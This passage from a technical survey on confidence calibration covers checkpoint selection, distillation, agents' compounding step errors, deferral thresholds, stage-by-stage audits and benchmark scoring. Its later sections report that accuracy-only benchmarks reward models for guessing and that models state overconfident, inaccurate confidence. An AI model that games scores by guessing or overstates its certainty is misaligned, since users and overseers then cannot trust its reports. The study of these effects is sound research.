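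NeSCal's advantage over ordinary training also shrank after scaling. About three quarters of it remained with ResNet-50, under half with WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and only 4% with WideResNet on CIFAR-10. NeSCal still had the lowest log loss of the eight methods after scaling in seven of the eight image and tabular settings. When Horowitz and Gal combined every training method with five recalibrators, three of which use the network's internal representations, NeSCal had the lowest loss in six of those eight settings. It also separated right from wrong answers better than ordinary training in all five image settings. Its gains on text and tabular data were small, between 0.4% and 1.3% before scaling.

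Horowitz and Gal chose checkpoints and settings by log loss on validation data, apparently before any recalibration. This may have affected the ranking, because a method whose best checkpoint for recalibration came later in training would not have been compared at that checkpoint.

### Refine, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint by refinement error instead. Suppose that after 50 epochs a network has a refinement error of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.05, and after 120 epochs the figures are 0.76 and 0.15. The total loss rises from 0.85 to 0.91, so ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier network. If recalibration removes all the calibration error, the later network has the lower final loss, 0.76 against 0.80.

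Since nobody can compute refinement error exactly from a finite sample, the method uses the loss after temperature scaling as an estimate:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set and record the loss after scaling.
2. At the end of training, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss.
3. Apply that checkpoint's fitted temperature.

A single temperature is hard to overfit, so using the same validation set for fitting and scoring worked about as well as cross-validation. Berta and colleagues mix in a small share of the uniform distribution, $1/(N+1)$ for $N$ validation examples, to keep a perfect validation score from pushing every confidence to 1. This still allows temperatures below 1, which ensembles need.

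One experiment compared four rules for choosing the checkpoint, using two image classifiers trained ten times on each of three datasets. The table gives test log loss after temperature scaling in every case.

| Data and network | Lowest log loss | Lowest Brier score | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
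| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered log loss by about 3%. Accuracy and the Brier score barely changed, so the improvement probably came from fewer extreme errors, which log loss penalizes most. On CIFAR-10, stopping by Brier score did almost as well as the new rule and needs no temperature during training. On SVHN, the choice of rule made little difference.

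Berta and colleagues also tested 196 tabular datasets. The benefit became clear only once a dataset had about 10,000 examples, 1,600 of them for validation, and results on smaller datasets were noisy. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, where a validation set may contain only a hundred examples.

Their theoretical analysis explains why the two errors reach their minimums at different times. In logistic regression, a model computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability. For the simple two-class data they analyse, the relative sizes of the weights determine how well the model separates the classes, and therefore its refinement error. Temperature scaling multiplies all the weights by the same number, which changes only the model's confidence. Training adjusts the weights' relative sizes and overall scale at the same time, but the two need not reach their best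 values together.

If most features are about equally informative, calibration error tends to reach its minimum first, as it does in image classifiers. If only a few features are informative, refinement error can reach its minimum first. The analysis predicts that choosing by refinement error reduces log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% for some kinds of data.

### When the order of checkpoints reverses

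Choosing by the final result matters more when the later stage also averages models. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) define a reversal as a case where one model is better than another before a later stage but worse after it. They studied temperature scaling, ensembling, and stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters of checkpoints from a single training run.

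A clear example comes from a version of CIFAR-10 with human-assigned labels, about 40% of which were wrong. A single network had its lowest error rate at about epoch 5 and then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest error rate at about epoch 60. A developer who stopped each network at its own best epoch would have averaged checkpoints from too early in training.

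Ranjan and colleagues also found that the best network size changed after averaging. They varied the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each layer. On the noisy labels, the best single network had about 10 filters in its first block. After averaging, the best number was about 50 for the error rate and about 25 for log loss after scaling. On satellite images, the ranking of two learning-rate schedules also reversed, and choosing the model after all three transformations lowered the error rate by more than 3 percentage points.

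Ranjan and colleagues suggest that averaging suppresses what a network learns from wrong labels. A network changed its predictions between consecutive epochs about twice as often on mislabelled training images as on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels unstable predictions and keeps stable ones. In line with this, weight averaging lowered the training error on correctly labelled images and raised it on mislabelled ones.

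Temperature scaling causes reversals for a different reason. Removing overconfidence can change which checkpoint has the lower loss. In these networks, the fitted temperature rose during training, so later checkpoints had more overconfidence to remove.

The paper's one language-model result comes from an instruction-tuning dataset. Choosing checkpoints after weight averaging, ensembling and temperature scaling improved MMLU accuracy more than 1.5 times as much as choosing them beforehand. This supports choosing checkpoints after these steps when fine-tuning, but the result is about accuracy, not calibration.

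### What a student learns from its teacher's confidence

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. If the teacher gives class $k$ a probability of $q_k$ and the student gives it $p_k$, the loss on an example is

$$\ell = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student also learns the teacher's confidence. If a teacher gives 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, a student that copies the 0.80 but is right only 72% of the time is overconfident by 0.08. Recalibrating the student can correct this overconfidence.

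A teacher's probabilities for wrong classes are useful too. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "car". The student learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a car. Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, so a label-smoothed teacher might give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Its confidence in "cat" is the same, but the student can no longer learn the resemblance to a dog. No temperature can restore the difference between "dog" and "car", because equal logits stay equal when divided by the same number.

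*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing improved teachers but harmed the students they trained. A developer who judged only the teacher would have chosen the wrong training method. But the distillation experiments used image classifiers, and language models are often distilled differently, by training the student on text the teacher wrote instead of on the teacher's probabilities.

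If the student trains on a random selection of the teacher's answers, it still does best by matching the teacher's distribution. Keeping only correct answers changes the distribution it learns. Suppose a set of questions looks alike to both models, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. If a calibrated teacher samples A and B in those proportions, correct A answers make up $0.7^2 = 0.49$ of its samples and correct B answers make up $0.3^2 = 0.09$. A student trained on all the correct answers learns to give A a probability of $0.49/0.58 = 0.84$, which is too high.

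This filter squares the odds, but temperature scaling can undo that distortion for single-token answers. Keeping exactly one correct answer per question would avoid the distortion, as long as the teacher finds a correct answer to every question. The calculation assumes that the student does not memorize its examples, since memorization would raise its confidence further.

Evidence from reasoning models is indirect. Damani and colleagues trained a model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and then applied RLCR, so their results do not show how training on those solutions alone affected calibration.

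### When the later stage retrains the weights

Language models are often trained further after pre-training or fine-tuning. The limit on recalibration doesn't apply to this training, because it can use information that the model's reported confidence lacks. Berta and colleagues note that refinement error can also describe a network's internal state. Since the network computes its output from that state, the state's refinement error can't be higher than the output's. The difference is how much the output's refinement error could fall if the network made better use of the state.

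Calibration-aware fine-tuning is one such repair. But information that survives in a model may still be hard to recover, as Damani and colleagues found when they trained only the stated confidence of a finished RLVR model.

Retraining can also destroy an earlier stage's gains. A recalibration map changes confidence in a known way, whereas an RLVR run can push a calibrated model towards full confidence in every answer. Low refinement error before such a run therefore does not guarantee the same afterwards. The principle of judging an early stage by the final result still holds, but applying it to language models takes much more compute. To compare three ways of fine-tuning, a developer may have to run the same reinforcement learning three times. Shorter runs would take less compute, but they may not predict the result of a full one.

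The less resource-intensive version of the test should still work when recalibration is the only later stage. Berta and colleagues suggest using their method to fine-tune foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, because training past the lowest loss can help during fine-tuning. They did not test this use.

The criterion has to change for free-text answers. An image classifier's log loss depends on the probability of the right class, so wrong predictions raise it. A language model's confidence usually refers only to its own answer, so a model can score well by being reliably wrong with low confidence, as in training on the squared error alone. A checkpoint that gets 10% of its answers right and gives each a confidence of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09. One that gets 60% right, with well-calibrated confidences of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half,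 has a worse score of 0.15.

Accuracy minus the Brier score, as in the RLCR reward, is 0.01 for the poor checkpoint and 0.45 for the better one. A developer can fit a recalibration map for every saved checkpoint, ideally on separate questions, then compute this difference and keep the checkpoint with the highest value.

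## Systems of several components: how errors in confidence travel

Developers usually build a finished model into a larger system, where a retriever finds documents for it, other software acts on its output, and a person may check the result. Each component can make errors, and each passes on only part of the information about how reliable its output is. The system can therefore be badly calibrated even when the model is well calibrated.

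*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these handovers by who or what uses an uncertainty signal after a component produces it. The model may use it within a single request, for instance to abandon a weak line of reasoning. Another technical component may use it to decide whether to search again or call a stronger model. A person or an organization may use it to decide how far to trust an answer. If the signal is lost between two components, no reviewer or auditor can recover it later.

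### One question on its way through an assistant

In an example from the same paper, a staff member asks an assistant whether the travel budget policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The retriever finds passages about spending limits for employees but little about contractors. The table adds a tool call that looks up the remaining budget, and shows what a simple design would lose at each handover. A more careful design could lose less.

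| Handover | Passed on | Dropped | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever to model | The best-matching passages | The gap in coverage on contractors | Search again or draft an answer |
| Model to tool | A department and a year | Doubt about which department the user meant | Run the lookup or ask the user |
| Tool to model | A balance | The age of the record | Whether the purchase fits the budget |
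| Model to checker | A draft and one confidence value | Other answers the model considered likely | Return the draft or escalate it |
| Checker to person | A warning, or nothing | Which component caused the doubt | Approve, investigate or refuse |

A confidence value can also pass between components unchanged but be misread as the probability of something else. Suppose the checker is 90% confident that the draft agrees with the retrieved passages, and is calibrated for that judgment. If the passages contain the relevant rule only 70% of the time, and drafts written without it are wrong, about 63% of the answers are right. A component that treats 0.9 as the probability of a right answer is overconfident by 0.27. Recalibrating the checker on its own task would not help, because it is already calibrated for that task. Xia and colleagues call this object drift. Their survey describes such failures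 but does not measure how often they occur.

A confidence score can also be useful for one decision but not another. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that generate several lines of reasoning and give the more confident ones more weight in a vote. Methods with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. If a model gives every attempt at a question a confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are right, the score helps decide whether to escalate the question but not which attempt to choose.

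The same survey finds that most work on tool use covers when to call a tool but neglects errors in the tool's output. Multi-agent systems have a similar weakness, since one agent may treat another's uncertain claim as a fact.

### What retrieved text does to confidence

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied the passages in the prompt for models of about 7 billion parameters, testing Llama on English factual questions and Qwen on Chinese ones. The table shows Brier scores for semantic confidence, based on 16 samples, and for stated confidence under one of the four prompts they tried.

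| Passages in the prompt | Semantic, English | Stated, English | Semantic, Chinese | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.124 |

A single supporting passage cut the Brier score of semantic confidence by more than two thirds, even when it was mixed with 19 irrelevant ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated in this case, but much of the improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better calibration, because a model that is right 97% of the time scores 0.03 even if its confidence is always 100%.

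With only irrelevant passages, semantic confidence got worse, but stated confidence improved sharply in English. These scores exclude refusals, and the models often refused in this condition, including on questions they could answer correctly without passages. The first two rows therefore cover different sets of answers, which may explain part of the change.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, also tested misleading text. They gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two machine-written passages. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, average stated confidence hardly changed. The paper reports that ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, while AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%. Adding irrelevant passages instead raised average confidence and lowered AUROC by 8.6% and 15.7%.

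Recalibration alone can't correct for misleading text if accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. It would need a second input that shows whether the passages conflict, and handovers between components often drop this kind of information.

Calibration was also poor with ordinary retrieval. When Liu and colleagues gave four open models three passages from a Wikipedia search, ECE averaged between 0.41 and 0.58 across four question sets. They then fine-tuned models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges the passages before it answers, and reported ECE improvements of 10.9% on familiar data and 8.0% on other data. Under one of their training rules, a model should rely on its own knowledge when a retrieved passage contradicts the right answer, because it can't reliably tell which passage is true. An operator whose documents are more reliable than the model's memory may not want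 that rule.

### Ten steps that must all succeed

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Suppose a task has ten steps that succeed or fail independently, all ten must succeed, and the agent cannot repair a failure. If the agent reports 0.95 confidence in each step, the implied probability that the task succeeds is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If each step actually succeeds with probability 0.90, the true probability is $0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$. An overconfidence of 0.05 per step becomes 0.25 for the whole task.

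Calibrating each step is not enough to predict how often a ten-step task succeeds, because that also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. With a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.95 at every step, the task succeeds about 60% of the time if the steps fail independently. If a single cause, such as a misread instruction, makes all ten steps fail together, the task succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the ten 5% risks add up and the task succeeds only 50% of the time.

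Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relation for two steps. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$.

Multiplying the chances of success for each step gives the chance that all steps succeed, provided each chance is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. If ten steps always succeed or fail together, these chances are 0.95 for the first step and 1 for each of the others, so the product is 0.95. An agent's confidence in a step may differ from this conditional chance, because an earlier step may have failed without the agent detecting it.

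Lin and colleagues measured how much compounding matters. They had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence at single steps contributed 0.468 to the error, and dependence between steps had an effect about a tenth as large.

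Dependence had a larger effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must find and move objects within 50 steps. The study counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. With Qwen3.5-9B, the success rates for the first 20 steps multiply to 49%, but the agent got all 20 right in 62% of runs.

Many agents can retry, which breaks the assumption that failures are final. If the agent in the ten-step example noticed every failure and had one independent second attempt at each step, it would complete the task 98% of the time. Results from ALFWorld suggest that recovery is much harder. In 201 Qwen runs with an identified error, the agent's stated confidence in the first wrong action averaged 0.86. In 60% of these runs, the agent got back to a point where the remaining plan was as short as it had been before the error, but only 10% of them ended in success.

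### A calibration measure for whole runs

Because step confidences do not combine reliably, Lin and colleagues ask the agent after every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. They pair each forecast with the final outcome and calculate the ECE over all pairs, which they call the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). Early underconfidence can cancel late overconfidence in this measure, so they also report the average forecast minus the success rate at different points in the run, where a positive difference means overconfidence.

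| Task and model | Success rate | TC-ECE | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although the Gemini figure is based on only 13 forecasts. A likely reason is that successful runs tend to end early, so most of the runs still going are likely to fail, and the agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

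Ordinary recalibration hides the calibration gaps at late steps. Isotonic regression lowered the TC-ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.028 but left these gaps almost unchanged, because it applies the same correction to a forecast of 0.8 at step 1 and at step 6. In ALFWorld, the agents' confidence in single steps was too low throughout, while their late forecasts for the whole task were too high, so the two signals need separate corrections.

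The number of steps taken so far sometimes predicted a run's outcome better than the agent's own forecast did. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B, its AUROC was 0.755, against 0.533 for the forecast. Llama's forecast had an AUROC of 0.293, so it was usually higher in runs that failed. With Gemini on HotpotQA, the step number did no better than chance (0.495), and the forecast ranked runs better. These results cover four combinations of model and task, and Lin and colleagues do not claim they hold for agents in general. They left out estimators trained on features of whole runs, which may do better than a stated forecast.

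### Thresholds for answering, deferring and abstaining

A system chooses an action by comparing its confidence with a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the expected loss from each action. Suppose the loss is 100 for a wrong answer, 20 for abstaining and 10 for a review, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. Deferring to a reviewer then has an expected loss of $10 + 0.05 \times 100 = 15$, so abstaining is never the best choice. Answering with confidence $c$ has an expected loss of $100(1-c)$, so the system should answer if $c$ is above 0.85 and defer otherwise. On specialist questions that reviewers get right only 80% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 30, so the system should answer if $c$ is above 0.80 and abstain otherwise.

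The calculation is only as accurate as the confidence it uses. If the model is overconfident by 0.10, an answer at the threshold of 0.85 has an expected cost of 25 instead of 15.

In a task of many steps, the decision to step in should depend on the consequences of a failure as well as its probability. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Even if the two mistakes are equally likely, only the email is worth stopping the agent for. They therefore define the value of an intervention as the expected benefit of making it minus the expected benefit of letting the agent continue.

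Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested thresholds for accepting the verdicts of 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Each system read a patient's record and returned a verdict with a stated confidence, and a policy either accepted the verdict or sent it to a clinician. For each system, they chose the policy that met a reliability target while sending the fewest cases to clinicians, then tested it unchanged on new cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong.

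Both shares are high for such a modest target. If reviewers corrected every error, checking a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would be enough on average. Much of the review may therefore be due to reviewers' mistakes or the margin that the statistical test requires, so these figures reflect more than the quality of the confidence estimates.

### A fixed threshold after an upstream change

A threshold of 0.85 selects a different group of answers when the model's confidence scores change. Suppose the old model was calibrated and gave a confidence of 0.90 on 60% of questions and 0.50 on the rest. With the costs above, the system answered the first group and deferred the second. It was right 92% of the time overall and cost an average of 12 per question.

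A new model is still right on 90% of the first group and is now right on 60% of the second, but its confidences are 0.97 and 0.88, so every answer passes the threshold. The model's accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, while the system's accuracy falls from 92% to 78% and its cost rises to 22. Mapping the new confidences to 0.90 and 0.60 would restore the old result without changing the threshold.

Replacing a retriever can have the same effect, because irrelevant passages can raise confidence without adding evidence. Zhou and colleagues criticize systems that use a fixed, hand-chosen threshold to decide when to search, because the system's knowledge changes while the threshold stays the same. Conversely, a change that makes the model underconfident sends reviewers too many correct answers.

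Operators may not notice either problem, because the threshold also determines which answers people check. If reviewers see only deferred answers, nobody counts the errors among the accepted ones. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such controls during evaluation or correcting for the selection they cause. In a live system, operators can also send a small random share of accepted answers to reviewers.

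### Outputs that become training data

Many developers use models to write, label, filter or judge the data for the next model, so errors in confidence can outlast the system that produced them. Suppose a filter keeps machine-written labels with a confidence of at least 0.9, and the kept labels have an average confidence of 0.95. Among 10,000 kept labels, about 500 are wrong if the confidence is calibrated, and about 2,000 if it is 0.15 too high on average. Even a calibrated filter removes mostly hard questions, which leaves the next model with fewer examples of when to be unsure.

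A judge can also corrupt the data that developers use for recalibration. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then 75.5%. Recalibrating to these verdicts would leave the model overconfident by 5.5 percentage points, and a test that used the same judge would not detect the error.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that miscalibrated judges bias comparisons between models, that generators pass confident errors to the next round of training, and that filters select the wrong examples. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how large these effects are. Xia and colleagues add that tests of a single run cannot detect such feedback loops. A system may look well calibrated on a fixed test while the examples and rules it carries over from earlier runs gradually change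 its behaviour.

The preference-tuning experiment by Leng and colleagues provides more direct evidence. The reward model was biased towards high stated confidence, and the language model trained on its scores acquired the same bias. The experiment covers one round of training with one kind of judge, so it does not show whether the error grows, levels off or shrinks over several generations. To measure that, developers would need questions with human-checked answers, chosen without regard to any model's confidence and kept out of every round of training.

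## Finding which stage caused a change in calibration

A finished model has gone through several stages of training, and its calibration error doesn't show which stage caused the problem. Developers who keep a checkpoint after every stage can look for the cause by running the same test on each checkpoint.

### The same test at every checkpoint

Such an audit keeps the questions, the confidence signal, the sampling settings and the grading fixed:

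1. Collect questions with checked answers that no stage has trained on, and split them into two halves.
2. At each checkpoint, save the answer, confidence and verdict for every question, with an identifier for the question.
3. On one half, compute accuracy, average confidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC.
4. Fit a recalibration map on the other half, apply it, and compute the measures again. Do the same with the map from the previous checkpoint.

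The table shows an audit with invented numbers.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier with a new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| After preference tuning | 60% | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After RLVR | 66% | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Preference tuning raised ECE by 0.19 and RLVR raised it by another 0.15, but recalibration can fix the first increase and not the second. Preference tuning only raised the confidence values, so a new recalibration map brings the Brier score back to 0.15. After RLVR, every answer has the same confidence, so no map can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Fixing that needs a different reward or a different confidence signal.

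If the old map fails but a newly fitted one works, the confidence still carries the information and only its scale has changed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes a similar comparison with probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer from a network's internal state. During post-training, the accuracy of a probe fitted once changed differently from the accuracy of one refitted at each checkpoint.

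Their study also shows why the identifiers matter. In some errors, the probe found the right answer but the model gave it a low probability. These errors rose from 64 to 147 per 400 trials during the pre-training of a small model. The saved results had no trial identifiers, so they can't show whether individual trials moved into this group. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not measure calibration, but some of the public checkpoints they used would suit an audit. The OLMo 2 7B series, for example, has checkpoints from before and after SFT, after DPO, and at the end of post-training.

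### A two-by-two experiment

An audit of one series of checkpoints measures a stage's effect given the particular stages before it. To find out whether that effect depends on an earlier stage, a developer has to train four versions of the model: one with neither stage changed, two with only one of them changed, and one with both changed.

Suppose the question is whether preference tuning does more harm after a long fine-tuning run. The four ECE values here are invented:

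| | No preference tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT for one epoch | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| SFT for five epochs | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The extra epochs alone add 0.06 and preference tuning alone adds 0.10. If the effects simply added up, the model with both would have an ECE of $0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.18$. The interaction is the departure from this sum:

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00} = 0.26 - 0.08 - 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.08$$

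Here $y_{10}$ is the result with only the first change, $y_{01}$ with only the second, and so on. Preference tuning adds 0.10 to the error after one epoch of SFT and 0.18 after five, so there is no single answer to how much of the final error it caused.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the noise of all four results. If the four ECEs have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.02, the interaction has a standard error of 0.04, and the 0.08 in this example is only twice that. Differences between training runs add to the noise, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds.

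ECE can also show an interaction between two interventions when their effects on confidence are almost additive. Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results form a two-by-two design of averaging and temperature scaling. ECE was 0.098 for single networks, 0.059 after averaging, 0.021 after temperature scaling, and 0.132 when they scaled each network and then averaged. Adding the separate effects predicts an impossible ECE of −0.018 for the combination, so the interaction is 0.150. But ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and here the unscaled single networks were overconfident while both averages were underconfident. If each ECE reflects an error in one direction only, the signed gaps (average confidence minus accuracy) are about +0.10, −0.06, ±0.02 and −0.13, and their interaction is at most 0.05. A factorial experiment should therefore report the signed gap alongside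 ECE.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* comes closest to a factorial design for language models. It tests both base and tuned models with each of single-word, sentence, and chain-of-thought answers. Only the base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, so tuning and reasoning can each break calibration without the other. The design does not separate the stages of tuning.

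### What else differs between checkpoints

A public DPO checkpoint differs from the SFT checkpoint before it in its data as well as its objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, a developer can train one copy of the SFT model with DPO on a set of preference pairs and another with log loss on the preferred answers from the same pairs. If both copies become overconfident by the same amount, the change of objective is probably not the cause.

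The prompts also differ, because a base model usually needs worked examples to answer in the right form, while a chat model is designed to be used with its chat template. Testing the tuned model with and without the template separates the effect of the template from the effect of tuning, as in the MMLU comparison of six model pairs.

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE can't exceed its error rate. A stage that raises such a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% therefore lowers its maximum ECE from 0.40 to 0.20. This effect made RLVR appear to improve calibration on HotpotQA. Listing the changes in accuracy and average confidence separately prevents readers from mistaking a gain in accuracy for an improvement in calibration.

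Binning also distorts the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that ECE estimates are statistically biased and that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. For example, a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers spread evenly over ten bins has a measured ECE of about 0.03, because chance alone moves the accuracy in each bin away from its confidence. If a later stage pushes all the answers into one bin and keeps them calibrated, the measured ECE falls to about 0.01, although true calibration has not changed. The right baseline for each checkpoint is the ECE that a calibrated model would get with the same bins. It can be estimated by simulating verdicts with the model's own confidences as the true probabilities.

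A training stage's data may also have included the test questions. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.20 on new questions but has memorized 30% of the test questions and answers those correctly with full confidence. Its ECE on the whole test is 0.14, so the stage that trained on the test questions seems to have improved calibration. Testing on questions written after the training data was collected avoids this problem.

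Using the same grading method for every checkpoint can still favour some of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that language-model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, so a stage that makes answers longer could raise measured accuracy without making more of them right. Errors in the answer key lower measured accuracy instead. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of that dataset is flawed, so a model that is always right and fully confident could appear overconfident by about 0.03.

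### What developers publish

Outside researchers can audit only models whose intermediate checkpoints are public. For other models, they depend on what developers report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model reports and found that each covers dozens of benchmarks but none includes calibration results. They cite the GPT-4 report as an exception because it compared calibration before and after post-training, and they note that later releases did not do the same.

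They present the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose system card (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) appeared in September, so it can't show that the omission continues. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, and that reviewers treat a missing one as a gap in the method.

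Developers report abstention and false-statement rates more often than calibration, which these rates do not measure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty and describes it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. A model can do both well and still give inaccurate confidence values. Suppose two models each decline 40 of 100 questions and answer 50 of the other 60 correctly. Their abstention and error rates are identical, but if one states 83% confidence in its answers and the other 99%, only the first is calibrated, because about 83% of the answers are correct.

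Conversely, a model that is always wrong but states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Kalai and colleagues make this point about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions that does report calibration error. On the leaderboard they examined, all models had an accuracy below 30% and most had a calibration error above 70%. Models with this accuracy would have about the same calibration error if they stated full confidence in every answer.

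### How benchmark scores reach every stage

A stage-by-stage audit can miss a cause that acts on all the stages. Developers choose data, training methods and checkpoints by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give credit only for right answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its scoring guide, an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

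Such scoring would penalize the model that Gekhman and colleagues taught to say "I don't know", because it got fewer questions right (about 36%, down from 43%). But the share it got wrong fell from 57% to about 22%. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero, the average score per question rises from −0.14 to +0.14.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing such a penalty into the question. The instructions name a threshold $t$ and explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer with a probability $c$ of being right is then

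$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. With $t = 0$, errors lose no points, so guessing always raises the expected score, as on ordinary benchmarks.

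A model has behavioural calibration if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Testers can check this by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

### Two models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini to show what accuracy alone does not measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* calls the second model gpt-5-thinking-mini and lists it as o4-mini's successor. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, once with the question alone and once with instructions that only correct answers count.

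| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| New run, plain question | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| New run, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes about three times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

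The new run also suggests that GPT-5-mini chose well when to abstain. It was right on 43% of the plain questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so about 9% of these extra guesses were right, assuming that its other answers stayed the same. This is evidence of discrimination but provides little evidence about calibration, because the test did not record confidence values.

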